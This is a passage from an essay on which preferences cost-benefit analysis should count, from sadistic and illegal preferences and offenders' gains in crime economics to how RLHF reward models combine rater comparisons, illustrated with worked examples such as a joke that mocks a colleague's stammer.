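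This filter removes what the woman in Oslo would pay to save a forest in Borneo. She may be right to care about the forest, but her own life goes no better if it survives without her knowing. The filter also removes offence at how other people behave. In the restaurant example, offers from strangers offended by the owner's racism would no longer count, so he would outbid his black customers by $500, provided that running a white restaurant is part of what makes his own life go well.

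It can be hard to say where a person's own welfare ends. A mother who spends ten years caring for a sick child has made the child's recovery part of her life, so the recovery may well benefit her as well as the child. If so, we have to accept something similar about people who devote their lives to worse projects. Victor has looked forward to this beating for a year, and it would give him great pleasure. By any ordinary standard of what makes someone's life go well in his own judgment, Victor's preference concerns his own welfare, so it counts.

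Some critics would replace preferences with happiness. In *Welfare as Happiness*, Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2010) complain that preference theorists exclude many of people's actual preferences "by fiat" until only those that make people happy are left. They think it would be simpler to define welfare as happiness, meaning how a person feels from moment to moment. This would solve the problem of people who pay for things they don't enjoy, but not the problem of Victor, who would enjoy the beating very much.

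Adler and Posner have a good answer, since they never claimed that welfare was the only thing that mattered. Bronsteen and colleagues adopt the same position, which Adler and Posner call "weak welfarism". Its supporters can accept that moral rights or fair shares may have value even when they do not increase total welfare. Hoffman and O'Shea separate the moral question of what makes a policy good from the practical question of how officials should choose one, and describe Adler and Posner's cost-benefit analysis as an answer to the second. Adler and Posner can therefore record Victor's pleasure as a gain and still say that an official must not permit the beating, because Nina has a right not to be beaten. Her protection then comes from that right and would be just as strong without the filter.

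### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson go further, because they treat preferences only as evidence of welfare. An analyst who followed them would give weight to an offer only if the person making it was pursuing his own interests and judged them reasonably well.

Sunstein, in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, describes several people whose offers are poor evidence of their welfare. Wilson, a rich New Yorker, would pay $1 million for a summer house in Colorado. If she bought it, she would miss her friends and soon stop going, so she would be better off with the money. Andrews, who is poor, won't pay $600 for health insurance that would greatly improve her life. Both are bad at predicting how they will feel later, which is a common failing, and neither is being unselfish or spiteful.

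This approach has difficulty with offers made out of kindness. If the sister who would pay $8,000 to keep Nina safe is thinking only of Nina, her offer is weak evidence about her own welfare, and an analyst might disregard it. But she knows a great deal about Nina's welfare, so the offer may still be good evidence about that. A sensible analyst would use it that way, and would not ignore a parent's bid just because it was made for a child.

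Victor meets both of Hausman and McPherson's conditions. He wants the beating for his own enjoyment, and he is right that he will enjoy it, so his offer is good evidence that he would benefit. One could object that cruel pleasures are never good for the people who have them, as some ancient philosophers believed. Hausman and McPherson cannot use that argument, because they want their defence of welfare economics to work without any philosophical theory of well-being. Their best answer is that an economist who reports what would benefit people has not yet said what anyone should do.

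Sunstein's view is similar. He holds that what people would pay matters only because of its connection to welfare. He also shares the common belief that malicious or sadistic preferences shouldn't count, even if people would pay a great deal to satisfy them, but he says he will not try to defend it. The connection to welfare would not justify this belief, since a malicious person can gain real welfare from getting what he wants.

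### Can any of the filters come from preference satisfaction alone?

The table shows how the six filters treat Victor's $10,000 and what each filter requires us to accept besides the idea that satisfying preferences is good.

| Filter | Does Victor's offer count? | What else we have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's antisocial preferences | No | Our duties to others come from goodwill |
| Dworkin's external preferences | Probably not | Equal concern forbids counting views about what others should get |
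| Goodin's laundering | Yes | A person's reflective wishes speak for him |
| Informed preferences | Yes | A wish based on a mistake is not what the person really wants |
| Adler and Posner's restriction | Yes, since he benefits | A preference matters only if satisfying it benefits its holder |
| Hausman and McPherson's evidence | Yes, as a sign that he benefits | Welfare matters, and preferences are a guide to it |

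The filters that add least to the view that only satisfying preferences matters do not exclude Victor's preference. When we correct Ron's mistake about his medicine, we are still trying to give him what he wants, so someone who holds that view could accept an informed-preference filter with little trouble. They could also accept Goodin's filter when people are glad to have an impulse ignored. In both cases the authority for changing the preference comes from the person who has it, and Victor gives nobody that authority.

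To exclude Victor's wish to beat Nina, we need a reason that Victor doesn't share. Suppose that his wish and a pianist's wish to play in a great hall are equally strong, informed and calm. If all that matters is how far people get what they want, satisfying either wish does the same amount of good. Harsanyi's filter counts the pianist's wish and ignores Victor's, so it must rely on some other difference between them. The obvious difference is that Victor wants to hurt somebody. That is an excellent reason to treat the two wishes differently, but it is not a fact about how strong they are.

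In their introduction, Sen and Williams reach a similar conclusion about external preferences. They distinguish between treating utility as a condition for having any value and treating it as the measure of how much value something has. Someone might hold that a preference has to exist before it can matter, yet give personal preferences more weight than equally strong external ones. Sen and Williams say that this means rejecting welfarism, the view that we should judge states of affairs only by people's utility. They also describe a moral principle as a requirement to ignore certain kinds of information. A total of dollar offers leaves out people's motives, which we would need to know to apply Harsanyi's filter.

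Bierbrauer reaches the same result from within economics, writing that the question of which preferences to consider "cannot be answered by an application of welfare analysis itself". He adds that an analyst who ignores dirty preferences may have to accept a lower total than would otherwise be possible. In the cake example, if we count everything the boys feel, an equal split produces less utility than giving Draco 80 slices. Albus should still cut the cake in half, but he cannot justify doing so on the ground that it maximizes total utility.

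Harsanyi's defenders can reply that we count people's preferences because we wish them well. If so, refusing to count malice follows from the reason for having the standard and isn't an exception added to it. Similarly, a doctor who treats patients out of concern for their health has no reason to help one patient poison another. This is the strongest defence of any of the six filters, and it explains why so many people who like satisfying preferences aren't tempted to include Victor's.

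The answer works because it makes goodwill the basic principle and treats preference satisfaction as only one way of acting on it. But goodwill requires more than Harsanyi's filter. A person who wished the orphans well would object to Hannibal's dinner whether or not Hannibal felt any malice, and would care what happened to Nina even if she had nothing to offer.

Goodwill may also require us to look for preferences that are missing. Sen and Williams point out that someone living under a harsh regime may lack the courage to want freedom, or enough experience of it to know what to want. Suppose Nina has suffered so many beatings that she no longer hopes to avoid the next one, and would pay only $10 to prevent it. An analyst who removes Victor's cruel preference, with its $10,000, still has to decide whether Nina's safety is worth $10, and removing more preferences will not help.

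## Whose gains do economists and governments refuse to count?

Victor is invented, but government analysts face a milder version of his case whenever a policy reduces crime. Suppose a town hires more police, and thieves take 100 fewer bicycles a year. Each bicycle is worth $400 to its owner and would have been worth $150 to the thief. If an analyst counts only the owners, the benefit is $40,000 a year. If she also subtracts what the thieves lose, it is $25,000. The extra police cost $30,000, so the benefit exceeds the cost only if the thieves' gains don't count.

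### The offender's gain

The American economist Gary Becker subtracted such gains in *Crime and Punishment* (1968; reprinted 1974), the article that founded the modern economics of crime. He wrote O for the number of offences, H for the harm they do and G for what the offenders gain. The net damage to society is then:

D(O) = H(O) − G(O)

For one bicycle, the net damage is $400 − $150 = $250.

Becker treated crime much as economists treat pollution. Suppose some drivers on a quiet road speed because they are late for something important, and others because they enjoy it. The harm grows faster as speeding becomes more common, and each additional speeder has a weaker reason than the last. With H = 20O + 5O² and G = 100O − 5O², in dollars per night, the figures are:

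| Offences per night | Harm | Offenders' gain | Net damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $60 | $180 | −$120 |
| 4 | $160 | $320 | −$160 |
| 6 | $300 | $420 | −$120 |
| 8 | $480 | $480 | $0 |

If catching speeders costs nothing, the best number of offences is four, because the harm from one more would equal the driver's gain. A fine of $60, equal to that harm, deters only drivers who value speeding at less than $60. The fine works like a price, as in a cartoon Becker mentions of a police car with a sign inviting drivers to choose a speed they can afford at $5 for every mile over the limit.

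If every offence of a given kind does more harm than it brings in gain, the best number of offences is zero, and the fine should be high enough to deter them all. A follower of Becker would expect this to be true of murder and rape, but it depends on the figures. If a court measured the harm to Nina by the $3,000 she could pay to avoid a beating, and Victor would pay $10,000 to beat her, the beating would count as a net gain of $7,000. Victor could pay a $3,000 fine and still come out ahead.

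Becker saw obvious merit in the objection that no amount of money could compensate for murder or rape. He treated it as a case of a more general rule, that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender owns, so courts also need prison. This explains why a rapist goes to prison while a speeder pays a fine, but not why the rapist's gain was included in the calculation.

### Stigler's question

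Becker's colleague George Stigler raised that problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970; reprinted 1974). He asked what evidence there was that society puts any positive value on the satisfaction people get from murder, rape or arson. He thought society had branded such satisfactions illicit.

Stigler thought Becker had included offenders' gains to avoid concluding that every offense should be punished as severely as possible. That conclusion would otherwise seem to follow, because making punishments harsher costs little and seems to deter more crime. By counting offenders' gains, Becker could answer that severe punishments would also deter people whose speeding does more good than harm.

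Stigler argued instead that if a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000, and that if courts execute people for minor assaults, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. Penalties must therefore rise with the seriousness of the crime, which allows mild penalties for minor crimes. Stigler also counted the conviction of innocent people as a cost of enforcement. These conclusions don't depend on valuing a murderer's satisfaction, so Becker's main reason for counting it is weaker than it looks.

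But leaving out every offender's gain has odd results too. Suppose a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns $500 worth of furniture to stay alive. If only the harm counts, her break-in is a loss of $500, and the law should try to deter it. Most people think her survival should count, and many legal systems would excuse her. Someone who accepts Stigler's point about murder still has to say which offenders' gains to exclude. Stigler relied on what society had condemned, but societies have sometimes condemned acts that were not wrong.

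Many economists have continued to count the gains from harmful acts. An account of the theory on FindLaw, a legal website, includes them in its definition of social welfare. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, describes the usual aim as preventing only "inefficient" crimes, in which the criminal gains less than others lose.

A compromise is to count offenders' gains for less. McDonald (1987), also titled *Crime and Punishment*, generalises Becker's theory by giving victims and offenders different weights. If Victor's gain gets a weight of a quarter, his $10,000 counts as $2,500, and Nina's $3,000 is enough to protect her. But the gain of a man who would pay $15,000 would count as $3,750, which is more than her $3,000. Only a weight of zero would protect her however much an offender would pay.

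### A licence for rape

In his textbook, *Economic Analysis of Law*, Richard Posner calls punishment "the price that society charges for a criminal offense". Miller (1986), in *Economic Analysis of Legal Method and Law*, quotes this with alarm because he thinks punishment should be what a wrongdoer personally deserves. *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (Posner, 1985) expands the textbook's short treatment of crime and argues that the main purpose of criminal law is to stop people from bypassing the market. A man who wants a bicycle can make its owner an offer. If he won't pay the $400 she would accept, he values it less than she does, and if he will, he has no need to steal it. Posner could therefore condemn theft while still counting the thief's gain.

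This argument fails when the offender wants the force itself. A rapist who enjoys overpowering an unwilling woman cannot buy that from her, because her agreement would take away what he wants. Nobody can tell him to use the market instead, so his gain has to be compared directly with her loss. If officials sold permits to men whose gains were large enough, some permits could increase total value. Posner admitted in *Economic Analysis of Law* that his framework makes a licence for rape thinkable, though he did not propose one.

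### Letting the law decide

In *The social value of crime?* (1990), Lewin and Trumbull sided with Stigler in arguing against counting criminals' illicit gains. They relied on the idea of standing, which economists borrowed from law, where it means the right to bring a case. In cost-benefit analysis, a person or preference has standing if the analyst should count it. Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae had brought the issue to analysts' attention in 1986, and their hard cases included people who break the law.

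Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, divide the issue into where, who and what: which territory an analyst must include, which people in it, and which of their preferences. A bicycle thief who lives in the town meets the first two criteria, so if the town opens a clinic, his better health counts like anyone else's. The analyst must decide separately whether to count his desire for other people's bicycles.

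William Trumbull proposed a general answer in 1990. Analysts already accept that budgets limit what people can offer, and he thought they should accept legal limits in the same way. A thief's gain would not count, because the law doesn't let him take it. The proposal suits an official who wants to avoid moral argument. It gives Victor's offer a weight of zero because assault is illegal. It also settles who holds the right, which wealth maximisation alone could not do. Since Nina has a legal right to refuse a beating, the analyst can measure her loss by what she would demand to accept one.

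But people also use cost-benefit analysis to decide what the law should be. Posner's law against homosexual acts had benefits of $20 million and costs of $15 million, the sum needed to compensate the people it restricts. Once the law is in force, what those people want is illegal. An analyst who leaves out illegal wants would remove their $15 million, and the law's net benefit would appear to rise from $5 million to $20 million. Almost any ban would look better after it passed. Lewin defended his position in 1993 in *Neither boxed in nor circular*, but the charge of circularity is hard to escape if the law under review also decides whose losses count.

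A defender could set aside the law under review and apply only the rest of the law, such as the constitution. This is a sensible rule for an official choosing a speed limit or a safety standard, since redesigning the constitution isn't his job. But anyone who has to judge the constitution itself still faces the problem.

A society whose law permits slavery is a harder test. Suppose its government is considering a patrol to catch runaway slaves, at a cost of $20,000 a year. The owners would pay $50,000 to get the runaways back. The runaways have no money, but sympathetic neighbours would pay $35,000 to keep them free. If the analyst counts every offer, the patrol fails by $5,000:

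$50,000 − $35,000 − $20,000 = −$5,000

Now suppose she leaves out whatever the law forbids. Running away is a crime and so is helping a runaway, so she drops the neighbours' $35,000. She keeps the owners' $50,000, because they want the return of what the law calls their property. The patrol now passes by $30,000. In this case, filtering by law is worse than not filtering at all. The same filter would remove the owners' offers and protect the runaways only after the country had abolished slavery for some other reason.

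### Counting people's moral commitments

Eric Posner, Richard Posner's son, and Cass Sunstein also use the law to filter which gains count, but they start with a broader set than most analysts do. In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), they argue that agencies should include what people would pay to see their moral commitments honoured. In one of their examples, Sam gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins from tuna nets, and he is unhappy when he hears that dolphins have died in the nets. His unhappiness is a loss to him, and they think willingness to pay is the best available measure of it.

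They treat Sam's $1,000 as a measure of his own loss, not of what the dolphins are worth. If everyone like Sam disappeared, the human loss would fall to nothing, but killing dolphins unnecessarily would still be wrong. They compare this with the view of some philosophers that slavery is wrong even if nobody, including the slaves, believes it is. An agency should count the loss to people like Sam and consider the wrong to the dolphins separately. It should not count an offer from someone who would pay on principle but would lose no welfare if dolphins died.

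American regulators did something similar for a rule on rape in prisons, using a survey in which people outside prison would pay more than $300,000 to prevent a single case. If the rule prevented 100 cases a year, this would be a benefit of over $30 million. The figure measures outsiders' concern, not what the prisoners suffer, so it would fall if the public stopped caring about prisoners. Posner and Sunstein would answer that the wrong to the prisoners also matters. That is true, but an official who wanted to include it would have to value it some other way.

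Such surveys also produce figures that are hard to believe. If the average American said she would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, the total would be more than $1 billion. But there might be 1,000 equally good causes, and she would probably not pay $5,000 a year for all of them. Posner and Sunstein report a median household income of about $56,000 and a median charitable donation of about $2,520. People seem to offer more when a survey asks about one cause at a time, because they forget the others.

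Counting moral commitments could mean counting ugly ones, such as a willingness to pay to ban same-sex marriage, contraception or other people's religious practices. Posner and Sunstein, who give these examples, accept that a strict welfarist might have to count them all. But they would have agencies exclude any commitment that conflicts with the constitution or with statutes, such as a wish for racial segregation. They add that a liberal could accept their argument only for cases in which someone harms others.

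Posner and Sunstein also say that offers for some outcomes, such as acute human suffering, should not count even if those outcomes would please people. They acknowledge doubt about whether a utilitarian can justify this without another moral principle, but say they don't need to resolve it. An agency might need to if, for example, the law let it choose between two prison menus, the better of which cost $2 million more. Suppose half a million people would each pay $10 for the prisoners to have the worse menu, because they like the thought of the prisoners being miserable. Neither the menu nor the wish is illegal, so the legal filter doesn't exclude the $5 million. To exclude it, the agency has to rely on the rule against counting malice, for which Posner and Sunstein give no reason.

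### Should individual choice rule here?

Daniel Acland, who teaches public policy at Berkeley, would move the boundary in the opposite direction. In *What's in, what's out* (2021), he begins by noting that textbooks usually define cost-benefit analysis by the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires the analyst to include any effect that people would pay for or pay to avoid. Most analysts inconsistently leave out effects on rights and on the distribution of income, although people would pay for those too.

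Acland proposes counting an effect only if consumer sovereignty should govern it, meaning that each person's own choice should decide how much the effect matters. If a new road saves commuters time, it seems right to let them say what that time is worth to them. But few people think that whether a town may stop a religious minority from holding services should depend on how much each resident would pay. Acland would leave the right to worship out of the calculation and have people consider it separately.

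Leaving the whole matter out of the calculation helps Nina more than removing Victor's offer alone, because her $3,000 becomes irrelevant too. Nobody can then use her poverty to conclude that protecting her costs too much.

Acland also argues that including effects that don't belong does more harm than excluding some that do. This seems right when officials read more than the final total. If they leave a fine view out of the total, they can still mention it in the report, but if they include the right to worship, a rich majority may outbid the minority. Posner and Sunstein worry about the opposite mistake, because they think an agency that leaves out moral concerns treats those concerns as worthless. That worry is reasonable where a legislature or court looks only at the total.

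Acland's proposal is explicitly moral. We cannot learn whether individual choice *should* govern a beating by asking what anyone would pay for it. Victor might say that a beating is like any other purchase. Acland's rule excludes it only if we already think that choices about other people's bodies are not Victor's to make.

### What governments tell their analysts

American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations since the early 1980s. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, gives them detailed instructions in Circular A-4. The 2003 version recommended willingness to pay as a measure of benefits. It asked agencies to describe who gained and who lost, but did not ask them to give poorer people's dollars extra weight.

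OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 Circular A-4 with a version that let agencies use distributional weights, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that OMB kept its advice to take a global point of view, which gives people abroad more standing in American calculations.

Some scholars doubt that even the older method measured what Richard Posner wanted to maximise. Hemel (2025), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, points out that redistribution can reduce a society's total wealth, for example by discouraging work, and that the older method ignores this loss. He calls what the method measures "schmealth".

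The new circular lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered its withdrawal and told OMB to bring back the 2003 version, so agencies went back to counting every dollar equally. The timing of the order probably explains why Cordes (2026), who had reviewed the draft for OMB, dates the withdrawal to January, while Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, dates it to February. Robinson, who had commented on the drafts, later observed that OMB had not withdrawn a similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, its guidance on federal spending.

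These changes concern how much a dollar counts and which people count, but not what a person wants the dollar for. Boardman and colleagues find that most government agencies offer only vague or permissive guidance on which preferences should count.

British practice is clearer about thieves. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's manual, the Green Book, allowed analysts to count a pound about two and a half times as much for someone with half the typical income. When the Home Office estimated the cost of crime in 2018, it counted stolen property as a loss to the victim and did not subtract the thief's gain. By that method, preventing the theft of 100 bicycles worth £400 each would count as a benefit of £40,000. The thief's other interests still count, so if a new bus route saves him an hour a week, the transport department includes that hour in the route's benefits.

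## What does this mean for AI systems built to satisfy preferences?

A government analyst who leaves out a thief's gain usually does so deliberately. Companies that train AI systems on people's preferences also combine those preferences into a single measure, but their method can determine whose gains and losses count without anyone having decided it. Most of these systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

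### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. People known as raters or annotators read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a second program that scores answers, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

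The usual formula for fitting the scores comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a joke to tell at an office party. One answer mocks the stammer of a colleague named Tom, and the other makes fun of the coffee machine. The raters are Tom and two of his colleagues. The colleagues slightly prefer the joke about the stammer, and Tom hates it. The stammer joke wins two comparisons out of three, so the best fit makes the predicted chance equal to 2/3:

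r(stammer) − r(coffee) = ln((2/3) ÷ (1/3)) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The cruel joke gets the higher score. The difference is 0.69 whether Tom finds the joke slightly annoying or dreads coming to work for a month, because he can only choose one answer or the other.

The last step of training can magnify this difference. In an idealised version, this step multiplies the original odds of the stammer joke by e^(β × 0.69), where β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. If the model started out equally likely to tell either joke, the odds become 2 to 1 when β is 1, and 32 to 1 when β is 5. At 32 to 1, the model tells the cruel joke 97 per cent of the time, although a third of the raters objected to it. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before they fit a model, which removes Tom's objection altogether.

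### How much does a strong objection count?

A sum of dollars would partly reflect how strongly Tom feels. If each of the two colleagues would pay $5 to hear the stammer joke and Tom would pay $200 to prevent it, the joke fails by $190. But if Tom has only $8 and no credit, it passes by $2. A single comparison from each rater reflects neither wealth nor strength of feeling, so it is more like the one-person-one-vote scale in the shoplifter's case.

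The strength of a preference can affect the scores indirectly if people compare the same kinds of answers many times. Someone with a slight preference may choose differently from one day to the next, while someone with a strong preference nearly always chooses the same way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect.

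Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities in place of the scores. Each colleague gets half a unit more utility from the stammer joke than from the other joke, and so chooses it about 62 per cent of the time. Tom loses either 5 or 50 units from the stammer joke.

| Colleagues | Tom's loss | Total utility | Share of choices for the stammer joke | Difference in score |
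|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −4 | 41.7% | −0.33 |
| 2 | 50 | −49 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| 5 | 50 | −47.5 | 51.9% | +0.07 |

With two colleagues, Tom rejects the joke consistently enough to outweigh their preference for it. But he already rejects it almost every time when he loses 5 units, so making his loss ten times larger hardly changes the scores, and five slightly amused colleagues can outvote him however much he suffers.

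The method also assumes that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong feelings in different people, which is an interpersonal comparison. Raters also have a reason to exaggerate. If the two colleagues chose the stammer joke every time, as though they cared about it deeply, the difference in score would return to about 0.69. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when choices vary in this way, a rater can always gain by answering as if her preferences were stronger than they are.

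### A voting rule inside the reward model

With more than two possible answers, the scores depend on a voting rule that the developer may never have considered. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and no limits on the scores, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

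Suppose the chatbot could also decline to tell a joke. The two colleagues rank the stammer joke first, the coffee joke second and the refusal last. Tom ranks the coffee joke first, the refusal second and the stammer joke last. The two jokes then have equal Borda scores. The tie breaks in different directions if the developer adds a reworded copy of one of the answers:

| Possible answers | Stammer joke | Coffee joke | Winner |
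|---|---|---|---|
| Both jokes and a refusal | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| The same, plus a reworded refusal | 0.67 | 0.78 | Coffee joke |
| The same, plus a reworded coffee joke | 0.67 | 0.61 | Stammer joke |

The coffee joke does better when a second refusal is added, because everybody prefers the joke to refusing. It does worse when a near-copy of itself is added, because people split evenly between the two versions. Nobody's preferences have changed in either case. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so the number of copies may depend on how the developer collected the answers. Researchers have designed a version of the fit that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody still has to decide which answers count as similar.

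Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each request and follows that rater's choice. If each person in the original example made one firm choice, Tom would face the stammer joke two times out of three. The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's measurable features, that users make the same kinds of requests as the raters saw, and that the model chooses answers with the fitted probabilities instead of picking high-scoring answers even more often.

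The advantage of such a lottery is that raters who choose firmly cannot benefit by lying, because a lie matters only when the lottery picks the liar, who then gets an answer they like less. But the lottery can be very bad for total welfare when a few people feel strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can be arbitrarily close to all the welfare that the best possible model would have achieved.

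They also estimated the loss from four sets of real choices: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should receive surplus food, which group of characters should survive an accident, and which of two chatbot answers was better. The table shows what share of the highest possible total welfare an equal lottery would lose. The majority margin is the average difference between the larger and smaller shares of people, so 0.66 means an average split of 83 to 17.

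| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Surplus food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Accidents | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The lottery lost more welfare when people disagreed more, but the extreme case in the proof did not occur. The figure for accidents is rough because the estimated preferences predicted only about 60 per cent of people's other choices.

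Some of the 2,387 raters in the chatbot data did worse than they would have with a model that chose answers at random. This happened even under the model that produced the highest total welfare, so measuring the strength of preferences perfectly would not have protected everyone. These figures also count only the people who made the choices. For example, the total includes respondents' opinions about who should get a kidney, but not the needs of patients who weren't respondents.

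### Whose preferences count?

Tom at least took part in the comparisons, but a person hurt by a chatbot's answer is usually not one of its raters. Developers, like government analysts, have to decide who has standing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, who do not represent the world's population. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the choice of raters determines how much weight each kind of person gets. If only one rater in a hundred shares Tom's objection, the best-fitting difference in score rises from ln 2 (about 0.7) to ln 99 (about 4.6). If no rater shares it, the cruel joke wins every comparison, and the fit alone sets no upper limit on the difference.

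Paying users can also influence the system by taking their money elsewhere. Kazeev and Phan (2026) observe in *Position* that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch. A developer who responded only to this pressure would be judging answers partly by what people would pay, and would not account for the harm to someone like Tom, who doesn't pay for the chatbot his colleague uses to mock him.

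The developer's own preferences enter the data through the instructions to raters. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an earlier language model, it asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. A rater who found the stammer joke funny might therefore mark it down as harmful. Her choice would reflect OpenAI's standard rather than her own taste, but the reward model would be trained on it like any other choice. This simple method keeps cruel preferences out of the data by asking raters to apply a moral principle.

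A developer could try to replace its own standard with a public one by asking a wider range of people what they want, but it would still have to decide how to combine their answers, which was the original problem. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, though they meant different things by it, and no other value reached 25 per cent. Some respondents wanted limits on what the system will say or do, and others rejected them.

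Some respondents also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. For example, someone might object to a chatbot that mocked stammers unprompted but accept one that helped Tom write jokes about himself. People can't express this distinction by choosing between two answers. The evidence is limited, since the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, and two people who sorted their responses into categories agreed only moderately.

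### Russell and Gabriel

The computer scientist Stuart Russell considered cruel preferences in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He proposed building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and which begin uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. He represented one person's concern for another roughly like this:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + c × w(Bob)

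Here w is how well a person's own life goes, and c is how much Alice cares about Bob. c is positive if she is kind and negative if she is a sadist, so a sadistic Alice gains utility from Bob's misery.

Suppose the stammer joke takes 10 units from Tom's own welfare and affects his colleagues only through their dislike of him. If c is −0.2 for each of them, each gains 2 units when he suffers, and six colleagues gain 12. A machine that added up everyone's utilities would tell the joke. If it treated negative values of c as zero, the total would be −10 and it would not tell the joke. Russell, drawing on Harsanyi's argument from goodwill, thought designers could reasonably discount the wish to see others suffer, though they should be cautious. Pride and envy are harder to handle, because wanting to be better off than your neighbour is much more common than wanting him to be worse off, yet has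 the same effect in the formula.

Russell's proposal requires information about why people want things. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, comparisons don't show a rater's reasons. A colleague who enjoys Tom's humiliation and one who only likes the wordplay make the same choice, so a reward model trained on their choices cannot distinguish their motives. Even if every motive were known, the filter would not remove the second colleague's amusement, just as Harsanyi's exclusion did not remove the film company's profit from Nina's beating.

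Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that preferences are a poor final target for AI. He distinguished between AI that does what people say, what they intend, what they prefer, what would benefit them and what is morally right. People can prefer things that hurt themselves or others, so a system that followed their preferences would still need moral limits. But people disagree about morality, and Gabriel did not want developers to impose their views on everyone. He suggested looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, perhaps by building on human rights, by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, or by voting.

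Each method could produce a different answer. Human rights clearly protect Tom from torture, but they offer much less guidance about a joke. A vote could produce the same result as the comparisons. Gabriel's argument explains why developers need principles beyond preferences, but it leaves much of the choice of principles unresolved.

### Would a better way of adding up protect Tom?

Some researchers hope to solve these problems by collecting better information and combining it more carefully. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person give enough information about the range of preferences in a population to pursue almost any measure of social welfare. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. These methods could show that Tom's objection is much stronger than his colleagues' amusement, in which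 case a plain sum of utilities would favour him.

Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, which makes it harder to justify a very bad result for one person. Suppose the coffee joke gives everybody 2 units, while the stammer joke gives each colleague 2.5 and Tom 0.1. With two colleagues, the product is 8 for the coffee joke and about 0.6 for the stammer joke. But each extra colleague raises the stammer joke's product relative to the coffee joke's by a factor of 1.25, so with 14 colleagues the stammer joke has the higher product. A large enough group can still outweigh Tom's bad result, though the group has to be larger than it would under addition.

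Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't give each answer a single score. The developer looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in pairwise votes. This works well when majority preferences form a cycle, as they sometimes do, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If nobody knows which rater made which choice, no other rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of welfare. But when one answer beats each of the others by a majority, the method always chooses that answer. The stammer joke beats both the coffee joke and the refusal by two votes to one, so Tom would hear it every time.

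To protect people more directly, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total welfare while keeping every person above a minimum. When they tested this on the chatbot data, it removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare. Most of that reduction came from a few people whose minimums were hard to meet.

But a minimum protects people regardless of what they want. Suppose everyone must do at least as well as they would with a model that chose at random, and the model gets only one request, which it can answer only with one of the two jokes. Tom falls below his minimum if the model tells the stammer joke more than half the time, and his colleagues fall below theirs if it tells the joke less than half the time. The only acceptable model therefore tells each joke half the time. With many requests, a developer could compensate the colleagues with answers they like on other subjects,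 but the rule would still treat their disappointment at not hearing Tom mocked as a loss that may need compensation.

In other cases, the victim is not a rater. If all the raters prefer the stammer joke, it should get the higher score under a basic requirement called unanimity. Halpern and colleagues say that a method that violates unanimity fails to use the strongest possible sign of agreement. That is a fair criticism of a method for combining the raters' views, but the raters may agree so easily because the joke isn't about them.

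### Standards that do not come from a count

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. They think a system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. A good human assistant would probably refuse to write a speech that humiliated a colleague, even if most of the office wanted to hear it. The colleague would also have a say in setting the standard, because assistants' behaviour affects him.

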